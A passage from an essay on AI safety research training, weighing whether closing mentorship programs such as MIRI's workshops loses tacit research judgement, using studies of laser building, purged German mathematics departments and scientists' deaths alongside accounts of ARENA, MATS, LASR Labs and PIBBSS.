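Even if the older researchers had real skill, newcomers may have been right to choose easier problems. One person replied to Wentworth that this habit, which he calls streetlighting, is an efficient way to set priorities and causes trouble only when people can't also take relevance into account.

Wentworth could accept the reply's argument for counting tractability and still see little value in much popular work, because he thinks its relevance is close to zero. Suppose a project's expected value is its relevance multiplied by its chance of success. A hard project with a relevance of 100 and a 1 percent chance is worth 1. An easier one with a relevance of 5 and a 40 percent chance is worth 2, so a sensible newcomer would choose it. But if the easier project's relevance is really 1, it is worth only 0.4, and if its relevance is zero, it is worth nothing,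 however tractable it is.

Relevance can be hard to judge because theorists often disagree about which parts of alignment are hard. Christiano answered Yudkowsky's list of dangers with 27 disagreements. So a newcomer who gives up tractable work to tackle "the hard part" may be following one mentor's opinion. The same commenter blamed harmful streetlighting mainly on incentives, and expected better incentives to do more good than smarter recruits.

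Another commenter compared progress to a chain in which nobody knows the first link. If the hard parts are far out of reach, researchers have to start with easier problems, accept that much of their work will lead nowhere, and keep checking whether the hard parts have come within reach. I find this persuasive, but the checking requires people who understand the hard parts well enough to tell when that has happened. A field could suffer if it stopped training those people, even if nearly all its work was on easier problems.

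### A theorist who defends the mainstream

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's view is useful because he does not want theory to disappear. He helped organize ILIAD, the conference that Wentworth praised, and he thinks mathematical research on alignment is neglected and possibly crucial. He was flattered by the praise but uncomfortable at being drawn into what he called an alignment culture war.

He thinks it is silly to dismiss the whole mainstream. He is excited by sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into pieces that people may be able to interpret, and he considers research on AI debate vital. Frightening demonstrations probably influence policy more than a long conceptual essay does, even if they may not be deep science. He also expects experiments on deep learning to help theorists build a theory that fits real systems. He admits that theory may arrive too late or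 fail while more ordinary methods succeed.

Part of his complaint is that insulting other researchers makes it harder to win support for agent foundations. He also quotes Adam Shai, who disagrees with much of the mainstream but says that people like himself have to show that they can do better. Shai warns against settling into the role of an "outsider who makes no real progress even if they talk about cool stuff". Applying an idea to a real model is one of the main ways to find out whether it's any good.

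The replies to Gietelink Oldenziel were mostly about what the next researcher should work on. One respondent agreed that experimental work is valuable but thought it was now much less neglected, so an additional theorist would do more good. They also thought Wentworth was right to fear that theory would struggle to attract people and money as experimental work came to dominate. These views are compatible with nearly everything Gietelink Oldenziel says, which is the best reason not to count him among those who think little was lost.

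Another, less conciliatory critic argued that any alignment plan will fail if it doesn't deal with certain problems, which the critic called defeaters. The critic said newcomers keep producing plans that fail for these reasons even after hearing about them. Gietelink Oldenziel answered that people in the criticized fields understand the objection very well and are thinking hard about it, but the critic didn't believe him.

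A commenter who shares Wentworth's worries put some of the blame on the theorists, saying that they repeat the same general objection, often apparently without reading the papers they dismiss, and rarely explain how it applies to a particular experiment. But in the commenter's experience, experimental researchers are often willing to discuss how their work could fail, and sometimes change direction as a result. Wentworth had recently written a more detailed critique of AI control, the effort to keep AI systems from doing serious harm even if they are misaligned, but he expected almost nobody to do anything useful because of it. If the commenter is right, theorists could pass on some of their judgement by criticizing other people's experiments in detail, without reopening any programs.

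## Does research judgement need a mentor?

Theorists can teach research judgement through written criticism only if newcomers can learn it by reading. If reading is enough, a determined newcomer can recover most of what MIRI's workshops taught from its papers, which are still online. But if people learn judgement mainly by working with someone who already has it, ending a program can destroy knowledge even when every document survives. Sociologists and economists have studied this in older sciences, where a career leaves decades of records.

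### Copying a laser

Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that ran at atmospheric pressure. It was fairly cheap, and anyone who had already made the simplest version could make another in a few days. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traces how the technique spread, using interviews with scientists at seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and at five in North America that had helped it reach Britain.

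Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or phoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had sent someone to spend time there. Every laboratory that passed the skill on had built a working laser itself. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built a laser.

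The documents left out details such as the length of a wire. In Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins explains that someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, making the lead to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had been to another laboratory would build a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

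The experts couldn't have written better instructions, because they didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried this couldn't overcome the difficulties. But another British team filed the electrodes roughly to shape using templates, an American team used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

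Some of the gaps were deliberate, though. According to Collins, the early articles did little more than claim priority, and competing scientists answered a visitor's questions but volunteered nothing. So his study probably overstates how hard it is to learn from an honest and thorough text. A later article even listed manufacturers' part numbers, but the American laboratory trying to follow it began by phoning the authors to check the tolerances.

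The study is mildly encouraging for short programs. Only four of the twelve transfers Collins traced involved someone moving for a longer stay. Visits and phone calls were enough for the rest, so brief contact can pass on tacit knowledge. But the visitors were already physicists with laboratories of their own, and when an attempt failed they could go back and ask again. A newcomer at a two-week workshop has less to build on and may have nobody to ask after it ends.

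A laser also either works or doesn't, while poor research taste may not show for years. No alignment researcher has the equivalent of a working laser, so a newcomer can't choose a mentor by looking for one. Collins believed that theoretical work depends on tacit knowledge too, but he granted that this might have been harder to demonstrate in a theoretical field.

### Students who lost their professors

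Mathematics is much closer to agent foundations than laser building is, and the Nazi purge of mathematics professors provides something like an experiment. In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law expelling Jewish and "politically unreliable" people from the civil service, which included most professors. By the end of 1934 German universities had lost 41 of their 224 mathematics professors, or 18.3 percent. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17, while many departments lost none.

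In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) used the Nazi government's dismissal of professors to measure how much a department's professors matter to its doctoral students. This is usually hard to measure because the best students go to the best departments and might have done well anywhere. Waldinger compared the change in students' results at departments that lost professors with the change at departments that didn't. His data cover all 690 people who earned doctorates in mathematics from the 33 German departments between 1923 and 1938, and follow them through the rest of their careers.

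He rated each professor by citations to papers published from 1925 to 1932, and each department by the average of its professors. A department's rating could therefore rise if it lost someone less cited than the rest, as happened at several. A one-standard-deviation difference in this rating changed a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points, and the chance of later becoming a full professor by 10. These are large effects, since only about 24 percent of all students published in a top journal and 19 percent became full professors. Lifetime citations changed by 6.3, against an average of about 11.

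The dismissed professors' papers were presumably still in the libraries, so this is fairly direct evidence that students got something from good mathematicians that they couldn't get from reading their papers. It is less clear what that was. A professor could suggest a problem or spot a mistake, but could also write a recommendation that got the student a job. Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010) reported that the dismissals did the most harm to students whose supervisors had been highly cited, which fits both explanations.

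Newcomers seem to depend on the people around them more than established researchers do. In *Peer Effects in Science*, a companion study, Waldinger found that the quality of their department mattered a great deal to doctoral students but didn't affect professors' productivity. Professors did depend on good coauthors, who could be anywhere. His explanation is that young researchers don't yet have a network outside their university.

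Applying Waldinger's numbers to a two-week workshop would be a mistake. Students spent about three years on a thesis, and two weeks is little more than 1 percent of that. If the benefit built up evenly, a workshop would raise the chance of a top publication by less than a fifth of a percentage point. It probably doesn't build up evenly, since a mentor might talk someone out of a hopeless topic in an afternoon, but Waldinger's data can't show when the students benefited. His study is more relevant to the Oxford institute's two-year program, at least for scholars who worked closely with senior staff.

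### After a leading scientist dies

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active. They matched these scientists' coauthors with similar coauthors of eminent scientists who had not died, and compared the two groups' later publications. After a death, coauthors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 percent. The drop took three or four years to become statistically clear and showed no sign of recovery.

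Coauthors who worked on the topics closest to the star's lost the most, about 12 percent. Having worked in the same place as the star made no difference, and coauthors of stars with good connections to funders did no worse than the rest. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the coauthors had mainly lost a source of ideas, and evidently the star's old papers did not make up for losing further conversations.

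Nearly everyone in this study, however, was already on the faculty of a medical school, and the economists warn that their results capture effects among peers, not mentorship. Former trainees of the star didn't suffer more than other coauthors. People with a very loose connection, whose names always appeared in the middle of a long list of authors, didn't seem to lose anything overall. A workshop participant who never speaks to the mentors again may be in much the same position, though a newcomer could have learned something in those two weeks that an established scientist already knew.

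A decade later, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined what happened to the stars' fields. This time the sample was 452 deaths, including many that followed a long illness. Publications by the star's former collaborators fell by about 21 percent in the affected areas, compared with similar areas where the star had lived. Publications by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent, and within five years that increase had fully offset the decline.

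Most of the new work came from scientists who had hardly published in the area before. They worked on its central questions but cited different, more recent literature, and an unusual number of their papers became highly cited. The stars had rarely held positions that let them block rivals' grants or papers, so outsiders had apparently preferred not to challenge them. Fewer outsiders entered areas where the star's collaborators sat on funding panels, and perhaps also areas where the researchers formed a close-knit group.

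This result will appeal to anyone who shares Jan Kulveit's worry that too many people learned to think like Yudkowsky. If a dominant school discourages other approaches, its decline might improve the field. But the newcomers in these studies were new to the area, not necessarily to science, and many must have learned to do research from mentors elsewhere. Their total output didn't rise either, so other areas lost the work they would have done there. American medical schools also have more than 200,000 faculty members to draw on. The economists advise against applying their results to fields organized differently, such as pure mathematics, where teams are much smaller.

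Closing a workshop also takes away much less than a mentor's death does. Demski, for example, could still teach at AFFINE years after MIRI's summer program ended. The knowledge could be lost if he and others like him stop teaching, or if newcomers can no longer reach them.

### Apprenticeship in AI safety

Ryan Kidd, who heads MATS, thinks newcomers often need mentors. He writes that producing a researcher takes a long time, that many drop out, and that it "often requires apprenticeship (including illegible knowledge transfer)" with mentors who are in short supply. He gave this as the reason MATS concentrates on speeding up people who have already decided to work on AI safety. Without a program, he says, a junior researcher would have to get a grant, move to a city where the field is active and hope that a mentor answers an email.

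Kidd has watched far more newcomers than most people have, but he also runs an organization that supplies mentors. His word "often" allows that some people manage without one. He estimates that the field has only 2,000 to 4,000 full-time workers, so mentors would be scarce whether or not they were essential.

Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, gave a more specific reason in *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline*. He thought newcomers need a mental model of AI and of what could go wrong with it, and that the easiest way to get one is to copy someone else's. Reading isn't enough because they have to be able to "poke the model". Someone who has read that rewarding shutdown is a bad idea can repeat the conclusion, but with a mentor they can also ask what happens if the reward is very small, or if the system doesn't know the switch exists. Each answer shows them more of how the mentor thinks.

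Mentoring takes up a lot of a mentor's week. Hubinger mentored 14 people with help from the Stanford initiative. He talked to each of them for half an hour a week while they worked through shared readings and wrote about an existing piece of research. He then kept half of them to work on an open problem and talked to each for an hour a week. Each stage took seven hours of calls a week, and the second trained only seven people.

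Others in the same interviews were less sure that seniority helps. One suggested that senior people might not have more insight in a field with no agreed foundations. A commenter described how mentoring can go wrong even when the mentor is good. Newcomers who do what the mentor tells them lose the chance to contribute something the mentor hasn't thought of. But if the mentor tells them to think for themselves, they do it in the way they already know, and most people's ideas are unsurprising. A good mentor would presumably help newcomers get better at having ideas without choosing the ideas for them.

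Issa Rice complains that hardly anyone has worked out how to teach people to start having novel thoughts. In *AI safety technical pipeline does not teach how to start having novel thoughts*, a short note on a personal wiki, Rice says the usual approach is to give people books and posts, let them join discussions, and hope they learn to think well by osmosis. Newcomers who can't tell a crackpot from a genius may not even know whom to imitate. Rice expects that any agent foundations work they do will probably be useless, and mentions mentorship as a possible remedy but admits to having no solutions.

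### Putting the skill on paper

Rice found only three serious attempts to explain how to start having new ideas, all of them posts by Demski. The most practical is the *Alignment Research Field Guide*, written in 2019 for MIRIx groups, and much of it is about how people can think together. It compares research to moving a heavy block that only a few people can reach at once, so a group needs to find more places to take hold. It describes a conversation as one person trying to get an idea across and another trying to understand it. It also advises members to try to improve their own understanding, not just produce something that looks like research.

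Following the guide could help friends with no experienced researcher among them examine an idea carefully, and it would probably spare them some frustrating discussions, but one of them would still have to think of the right objection. Suppose one friend proposes rewarding a system for shutting down. Another could ask good questions until the proposal is clear, and both could be satisfied with it without wondering whether the system might press its own off switch to get the reward.

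The other two posts leave even more for the reader to work out. One explains the Zettelkasten method, a way of keeping notes on small linked cards, which helps people develop and connect ideas they already have. The other raises the good question of why some clever, well-informed people start producing ideas about AI safety while others only keep reading about it, but it doesn't teach anyone how to go from reading to producing ideas.

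Written exercises might work better, because they make readers do something. Rice wanted a list of easy open problems, like the ones a supervisor gives a first-year doctoral student. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research told the interviewer that the field needed more problem sets, perhaps in the middle of articles. Someone could easily write fifty flawed safety proposals, with the flaws explained at the back. A reader who worked through them honestly would surely get better at finding that kind of flaw.

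Learning research judgement without a mentor becomes difficult when problems have no known answers. John Maxwell proposed a tournament much like Benson-Tilsen's game of attacking safety designs, and the interviewer pointed out that the judges might have to be quite senior. Peers can do some of a mentor's work, as AFFINE's organizers hoped when they had participants tutor one another, but a group of beginners may agree on a bad objection. Logan, an interviewee who had funding to study Vanessa Kosoy's work, suggested one-on-one calls to pass on tacit knowledge and thought of recording them for other people. Listeners couldn't ask their own questions, but they would hear the order in which an expert asks questions, which a finished paper usually leaves out.

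People can probably learn known arguments, common mistakes and how to run a discussion from written material, and enough written exercises can probably make some checks habitual. Written material seems much less useful for judging which of those lessons applies to a new proposal, or whether a problem deserves a year of work. This view is tentative because most of the evidence for it comes from work on lasers and from German mathematics departments, not from AI safety. Kidd, Hubinger and Rice speak from experience, but none of them compares newcomers who had a mentor with similar people who had only the reading.

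Kidd has at least discussed what MATS might gain from a fairer comparison, in which it would choose at random among its applicants and look at the results 6 to 18 months later. He has also warned that near-term measures of success in AI safety "might be highly misleading", because nobody can directly observe whether a program has reduced the risk of catastrophe. Publications and jobs would be especially poor measures if Wentworth is right about what the field rewards.

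A better measure might be whether people can find the flaw in an unfamiliar proposal, but even that would take more than one round of a program. Suppose 50 people get a mentor and 50 get only the reading, and a year later 45 percent of the first group find the flaw compared with 30 percent of the second. With groups this small, the margin of error on the difference is about 19 percentage points either way, so even a gap as large as 15 points could easily be luck. MIRI's summer program ran five times in all, and even if its organizers had tested everyone who attended, they might not have been able to tell whether the mentors made a difference.

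## Programs whose people and materials carried over

Outsiders can trace how some entry programs passed their work on to later ones. ARENA's organizers adopted materials from MLAB. MATS and PIBBSS continued after changing their names, and AI Safety Hub Labs, where small teams write a research paper together, became LASR Labs. Of these, only MLAB stopped altogether and had its materials taken up by another organization, so it is the best test of whether a course can continue without the people who wrote it.

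### Exercises that work without their authors

Redwood Research has no plans for a third run of MLAB but lets people request access to the curriculum. *ARENA 2.0* (McDougall and O'Rourke, 2023) credits MLAB as a source for ARENA's curriculum as a whole, but not for individual exercises, so it isn't clear which ones ARENA reused. ARENA also kept MLAB's emphasis on writing code instead of just reading about it.

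ARENA's participants spent five days on basics, such as how a neural network adjusts itself after an error. They spent the next eight on interpretability and on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Seven days of reinforcement learning followed, then four on training models across many processors at once. They spent the remaining time on a project of their own.

Other teachers can copy exercises like these because learners can check their answers by running them. For example, an exercise might ask learners to build a small transformer that predicts each word of a sentence from the words before it. A learner might mistakenly give the model access to the later words too, so that its predictions look accurate only because it is copying the answers. Whoever writes the exercise can add a short test that changes the last word of the sentence and checks whether the model's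 earlier predictions change. If they do, the model is using later words. The learner finds this out within seconds, even if whoever wrote the test left the field years ago.

A teacher who inherits a set of coding exercises can run them all in an afternoon and see which ones fail. The scientists who tried to build a TEA laser from published articles had no such test to show them what was missing.

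Someone still has to improve the materials, though. ARENA's participants gave the chapter on transformers and interpretability a median score of 9 out of 10 for structure, compared with 6 for reinforcement learning and 5 for training at scale. McDougall and O'Rourke think this was largely because fewer people had tried out the later chapters. Participants may also have just liked interpretability more. They complained that the later chapters relied on ready-made software that hid the details they had come to learn. The organizers planned to break up the chapter on training at scale and have people build more from scratch. They considered teaching in person one of the best ways to get quick feedback on the material, so an archive of exercises that nobody teaches from would probably stop improving.

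ML4Good, another training program, and people planning an interpretability program in Southeast Asia soon asked for parts of ARENA's version. More than 300 people had joined an online group to study it. Some of Redwood's ideas about teaching may therefore have reached people who had never heard of MLAB.

MLAB's community didn't carry over to ARENA, which couldn't offer the same access to Redwood Research's staff. Redwood had told potential teaching assistants that MLAB was a good way to get to know the company and the wider alignment community around San Francisco. ARENA instead introduced newcomers to a different community in London, where it worked beside MATS. Most of its participants had a one-on-one conversation with Joseph Bloom about their final projects and independent research, and 15 of the 16 who answered the exit survey said they had come away with more valuable connections in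 the field.

The organizers were less satisfied with how they taught judgement. They arranged talks and reading groups to help participants form their own views of the competing approaches to alignment, but found these less organized than they had hoped. They also had trouble measuring the result, since nobody could say which views were correct. For the next run, they planned to match the readings to the code. While participants programmed a system that learns from people's ratings, they would read about what happens when developers reward the wrong thing, because testing the program can't show whether a powerful system trained that way would be safe, only that the program learns from the ratings.

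Some participants changed their minds about what to do. Several became more interested in governance, which surprised the organizers, who had been trying to produce technical researchers. Others joined ERA's summer research fellowship in Cambridge, and OpenAI hired one for its team that tests models for dangerous capabilities. By the time of ARENA's call for a seventh run in early 2026, some of its alumni had started AI safety organizations.

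### MATS after Stanford

MATS kept Ryan Kidd, one of its early organizers, when it left Stanford's initiative. He and five others wrote about the summer 2023 round under the new name, and all six helped write about the following winter round.

The mentors changed much faster. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues) lists 15 for the summer round. MATS names 23 for the winter (its summary says 20), only seven of whom had mentored in an earlier round, so at least eight of the summer mentors did not return that winter. Those who did return included Evan Hubinger, who had taught some of the program's first trainees, and Vanessa Kosoy, who linked the program to the old MIRIx groups.

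Several of MATS's new mentors had already worked with newcomers elsewhere, so MATS benefited from experience it didn't have to provide. Francis Rhys Ward had just supervised a team at AI Safety Hub Labs, and Stephen Casper had helped mentor one of ARENA's final projects.

A change of mentors is especially important at MATS because of how it chooses scholars. Its leaders first choose the mentors, considering how much each person's research might reduce the risk of catastrophe, what trusted experts think of it, whether it might open up a new direction if existing approaches fail, and what the mentor would do without MATS. They then give more places to the mentors they expect to make the best use of another scholar. Finally, the mentors set most of the application questions and choose scholars to suit their own projects.

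MATS's winter round accepted 15 percent of its 429 applicants, but individual mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 2.6 to 33 percent. Apparently, one mentor could reject an applicant whom another would consider promising. MATS's selection standards can therefore change considerably when mentors leave, even if the program keeps its staff, name and application form.

The MATS organizers added one standard that doesn't depend on any particular mentor. At the suggestion of Ethan Perez, an AI safety researcher, they paid CodeSignal to test some of the people applying to work with mentors who ran experiments. Of the scholars MATS accepted, 40 percent had perfect scores, compared with 15 percent of applicants. The organizers planned to test more people next time. Next year's selectors can use the same test and know what a score means, but they would find it much harder to reuse somebody's sense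 that an applicant has good research taste.

MATS lists developing taste as one of its three aims, alongside deep technical ability and broad knowledge of the field. It asked scholars to submit research plans, which former scholars graded, so alumni passed on at least some of what they had learned. Scholars thought their taste had improved by an average of 1.35 points out of 10, and their breadth of knowledge by 1.93. These self-assessments are weak evidence, particularly for taste, because people who lack it may not realize that they do.

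MATS also changed how it prepares scholars. In earlier rounds, scholars took Alignment 201, an existing course on AI safety, before starting their research. For winter 2023–24, MATS replaced the course with discussions about AI safety strategy that ran alongside the research, partly because time was short and partly because of feedback from scholars. The timing fits the account of the former scholar who remembered a required course before MATS 4.0, the last round before the switch, but none before 8.0.

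Dropping the course didn't necessarily mean scholars knew less. MATS told applicants that its ideal candidate already knew about as much as someone who had taken an introductory alignment course. But it also encouraged others to apply, so some scholars could still arrive without the basics. Once there, they had to fit the discussions around a research project with a deadline.

Even within one round, preparation depended on the mentor. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, trained 30 people remotely for a month and then kept 10, partly based on a short research project. Hubinger had done something similar with his early trainees. Most of the winter scholars started work with their mentors almost immediately. That probably taught them more about doing research on a particular topic but gave them less time to ask whether the topic was a good one.

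### A format that is easy to hand over

In 2023, AI Safety Hub ran a program called AI Safety Hub Labs. It put participants into five teams, gave each team a more senior supervisor and asked it to write a paper in 12 weeks. It had no money to pay participants. When AI Safety Hub described the results, workshops had accepted three of the papers, and the organization was looking for people to organize the 2024 round.

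LASR Labs, which describes itself as previously AI Safety Hub Labs, kept the teams, the supervisors and the paper. It moved everyone to London to work full time and offered travel expenses and meals. For the round starting in January 2027, it offers £15,000 for 13 weeks, plus food and flights. Very few people can work for three months without pay, so the money has probably changed who applies more than any change to the teaching has.

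The organizers could afford it because the program attracted more money. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, recommended a grant of £37,359 to the older program (Open Philanthropy, *AI Safety Hub Safety Labs*). Open Philanthropy's *LASR Labs Fellowship Program* records a later grant of £230,010, about six times as much.

LASR also added an introductory week on research taste. In 2024, participants examined about a dozen possible projects, asked how each might make AI safer and said which they preferred. The organizers say this judgement often takes many years to develop. A week may still prevent some bad choices, but it gives people practice at choosing among projects that someone else came up with.

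The research topics seem to have moved toward experiments. One 2023 team did mostly mathematical work, comparing 17 ways of specifying a task for a reinforcement learning system to find out which can express tasks that others can't. The usual way is to give a reward that depends only on the system's present situation. That makes it hard to specify a task such as visiting a room exactly once, because being in the room doesn't show whether the system has been there before. By 2024 LASR was recommending its program to people excited about empirical projects, and the topics it lists for recent rounds, such as whether models can tell that someone is testing them, mostly involve studying trained models.

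Some of LASR's supervisors started out in these programs. Felix Hofstätter was on the 2023 team that studied deception in language models, and a researcher of the same name at Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behavior, has since supervised for LASR. It seems very likely that they are the same person. If so, he went from trainee to supervisor in about three years. Callum McDougall, who helped build ARENA and is now at Google DeepMind, has also supervised for LASR.

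Arcadia Impact, the organization behind LASR, went on to form an alignment team of eight, as Draganov and Robertson describe in *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team*. Arcadia had been working with the British government's AI Security Institute, partly through LASR, before it applied to the institute for money to hire researchers.

### PIBBSS under a new name

PIBBSS recruits people, usually with doctorates, from fields such as neuroscience and evolutionary biology, and pairs them with alignment researchers as mentors. In a fundraising appeal for its longer-term researchers, PIBBSS said it aimed to produce people who would lead new and unusual lines of research.

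Principles of Intelligence, formerly PIBBSS, still runs the PIBBSS Fellowship. The first round, in 2022, lasted 12 weeks and had 20 fellows and 14 mentors. The organization describes the current version as three months long with about 20 fellows, so the length and number of fellows have hardly changed.

PIBBSS also survived the departure of Nora, who had co-founded it and led it since 2021. In July 2024 she announced in *New Executive Team & Board* that she was leaving to work on AI safety at ARIA, a British government research agency. Her two successors had already been working at PIBBSS, one of them for about two years. Nora joined the new board along with Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, the theorist who helped organize ILIAD, so people could still ask her why PIBBSS did things a certain way.

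That summer's fellowship went ahead, and PIBBSS was pleased with the results. Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research, studied how often the features found by sparse autoencoders appear together. If two features each appeared independently in 10 percent of texts, they would appear together in about 1 percent. Clarke found that features don't appear independently and some combinations are much more common than others. Researchers who interpret each feature separately could therefore miss something.

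Other fellows did more theoretical work. Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, extended some of the mathematics behind singular learning theory, which researchers use to study how networks change during training. Mateusz Bagiński studied basic concepts of mind and agency, a topic close to agent foundations. Agustin Martinez Suñé worked on safety guarantees for AI agents. He also began setting up an AI safety scholarship program in Argentina.

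Six of the eight mentors who rated the outcomes gave them at least 7 out of 10. Most of them also thought mentoring had been more useful than their usual work. These ratings suggest that experienced researchers from other fields can do respectable work on AI safety within three months, although mentors may be generous about projects they helped to choose.

PIBBSS cut its closing retreat to fit its budget, and later thought the loss was bigger than it had expected. The following year, Open Philanthropy recommended grants of about $1.7 million for the fellowship, according to Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025). The organizers had also noticed that fellows were doing more work on present-day AI systems than in 2023, and they hoped to find a better balance between technical and theoretical projects.

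They have since added opportunities for mathematicians, including a six-week residency with Iliad. Principles of Intelligence also advertised two-year postdoctoral positions in Toronto on the mathematics of interpretability. These positions could support more theory about trained networks, which is closer to what sunwillrise wanted than to MIRI's older work.

Outsiders know much less about how PIBBSS selects people. Someone urged PIBBSS to publish how it chooses applicants and research priorities so that others could comment. clem acs agreed that this was important and didn't think PIBBSS did it very well. If all the organizers left at once, a successor could copy the timetable and the application form but would have to guess how they had judged whether a biologist was promising.

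### Why these handovers worked

It isn't very surprising that MATS and PIBBSS kept so much, because experienced people stayed through the change of name. Both programs show that a program can survive reorganization, which is easier than surviving a closure. MLAB and ARENA are stronger evidence about closures, but they are only one favorable case, because Redwood was willing to share its curriculum and others wanted to teach it.

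Sharing an office helped too. The London Initiative for Safe AI, a workspace for people in the field, has hosted ARENA, LASR, the PIBBSS fellowship and MATS scholars who stayed on after the main program. Over lunch, a newcomer can ask people from several programs about a problem. The laser builders Collins studied learned a great deal from brief visits to working laboratories, while these newcomers work in the same building for months. But several programs could suffer at once if the office closed.

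Trainees also carry ideas from one program to the next. ERA Fellowship's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists Zach Liu, who had done ARENA, and Jazon Szabo, who had completed both LASR and MATS and was teaching on BlueDot's courses. People like Szabo can compare how different mentors think and teach beginners some of what they learned. This overlap also makes success harder to measure, because ARENA counts an alumnus's place at MATS or LASR as a good outcome, and those programs may later count the same person's job as a good outcome of their own.

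Most of the clear successes are in empirical training. ARENA teaches engineering, LASR has moved toward experiments, and MATS now checks many applicants' coding. This may be partly because empirical work leaves a public record of code and papers, while a theorist who taught a successor through years of conversation would leave very little. Empirical skills also seem easier to hand over, because a new teacher can check whether code runs or an experiment replicates.

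PIBBSS is a partial exception. It has supported conceptual work through several rounds and a change of leadership, but largely by finding mentors who already knew how to do it. Its listed past mentors include John Wentworth, Abram Demski and Jan Kulveit. When McDougall stopped teaching at ARENA, other people could still teach from the exercises. If Demski stopped mentoring, a newcomer with a half-formed idea about agency could still read his posts, but would need to find someone else who could explain what was wrong with the idea.

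## Programs whose knowledge stayed with a few people

MIRI, where Demski worked until 2024, used to be the easiest place to find people who could explain what was wrong with a half-formed idea about agency. Newcomers met them through the summer program, the workshops for programmers and, less often, the MIRIx groups. All three have closed, and none has as obvious a successor as MLAB has in ARENA.

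### Two weeks with MIRI's researchers

The summer program began in 2015. Its organizers thought of it so late that they made it conditional on finding 14 good participants, and they expected people with very different backgrounds to teach one another. MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* gives the schedule for the following year. Fourteen participants, ranging from undergraduates to assistant professors, started with four days of CFAR's rationality training. After a rest day, they took a two-day course on MIRI's research agenda, then worked on research topics together for three days. After another day off, they spent the last three days practicing forecasting, discussing security, talking one-on-one with MIRI researchers and planning future work.

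The mathematics was unusual for an introductory course. The organizers' 2018 call for applicants, *AI Summer Fellows Program*, advertised crash courses in reflection, logical uncertainty and decision theory. Reflection is reasoning about oneself or about systems like oneself. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about things that follow from what one already knows. The millionth digit of pi is fixed, for example, but someone who hasn't calculated it should give each possible digit a probability of 10 percent. Ordinary probability theory has trouble with this because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs.

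In 2018, MIRI received more than 170 applications for 30 places, up from 50 for 20 places the year before (MIRI 2018). It thought that year's participants had studied alignment in more depth than earlier groups and started more lasting collaborations, some with MIRI staff. Six participants were MIRI's summer interns, who had ten weeks there, while most of the others had 18 days. The program was still small, with 64 places across its three editions from 2016 to 2018, about as many as MATS later filled in a single winter.

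One skill the organizers hoped to teach in 2019 was what they called deconfusion. Their announcement, *MIRI Summer Fellows Program*, describes it as noticing where ideas don't connect and asking why people think they know what they claim to know about the future of AI. For example, a participant might say that a very intelligent system would understand what people want and would therefore do it. Someone good at deconfusion would notice that understanding what people want doesn't imply doing it.

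The organizers chose participants largely by getting to know them. MIRI's *MSFP 2019 participant application* says the organizers wanted a sense of each applicant "as a person and as a thinker", and many of its questions were optional. The organizers then interviewed the finalists. An experienced interviewer may well pick out promising researchers this way, but a later organizer can't reuse the interviewer's impressions as MATS can reuse a coding test.

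MIRIx groups had much less contact with MIRI's staff, so a group without an experienced researcher had to rely on MIRI's papers and, from 2019, Demski's field guide.

### A workshop and a job interview

MIRI set up the AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops partly because it needed to hire. In 2018 it described them as invitation-only events for potential employees with strong engineering backgrounds. Anna Salamon of CFAR said that recruitment was only part of the purpose and that she hoped participants would go on to many different careers in AI safety.

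In *AIRCS Workshop*, Arthur describes one of these workshops in detail. He had been a postdoctoral researcher in logic and automata theory, and MIRI had already interviewed him twice and paid him to take a two-day programming test. The workshop lasted four days and five nights, with small-group sessions of about 70 minutes. Participants learned CFAR techniques such as double crux, in which two people who disagree look for a belief that would change both their minds if it proved false. They also did "circling", an exercise in which, as Arthur understood it, people try to say what they are feeling at that moment.

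In one session on AI, Buck Shlegeris, then at MIRI, compared the computing power of brains with that of computers. The comparison implied that existing supercomputers should have been able to simulate a human, yet nobody had come close. Shlegeris asked the group what was wrong with the argument. Arthur answered that a simulation would need to include the brain's surroundings too. He privately thought the whole approach was mistaken, because complicated programs don't work until someone has put careful effort into them, but he didn't feel able to explain this. Shlegeris was giving the group practice at finding flaws in an argument, which is close to what an experienced researcher does with a new off-switch proposal.

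Arthur left without knowing what he could do about alignment or why the staff thought the danger was so great. When he asked, one of them suggested reading the Alignment Forum, a website for technical research, and writing down any ideas he had. Someone who attended a similar CFAR workshop in 2016 wrote that they left just as confused.

The hiring made it harder for him to benefit from the teaching. Staff asked participants to practice on a personal problem, and one of Arthur's biggest was that he needed a job. He found it extremely awkward to talk openly about his feelings in front of people who might hire him. Shlegeris, who was also the recruiter, agreed that this was awkward and wished he knew how to do it better. He confirmed that the workshop had settled MIRI's decision not to make an offer, mainly because Arthur knew too little about AI safety. (Arthur still said he had appreciated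 going.)

The workshops did bring in some recruits. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reports that after eight workshops that year, one participant joined MIRI full time, four took internships and around ten seemed likely to join within a year. Several more went to other safety organizations. At about 15 people each, the workshops had room for about 120, so MIRI had by then hired about 1 percent of participants full time.

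Staff learned from the workshops too. Edward Kmett, a well-known programmer whom MIRI had hired, went to eight or ten of them to find out which ways of talking about AI risk worked with serious computer scientists and mathematicians. A later organizer would find what he learned very useful, but would probably have to ask him for it.

### A paper and its authors

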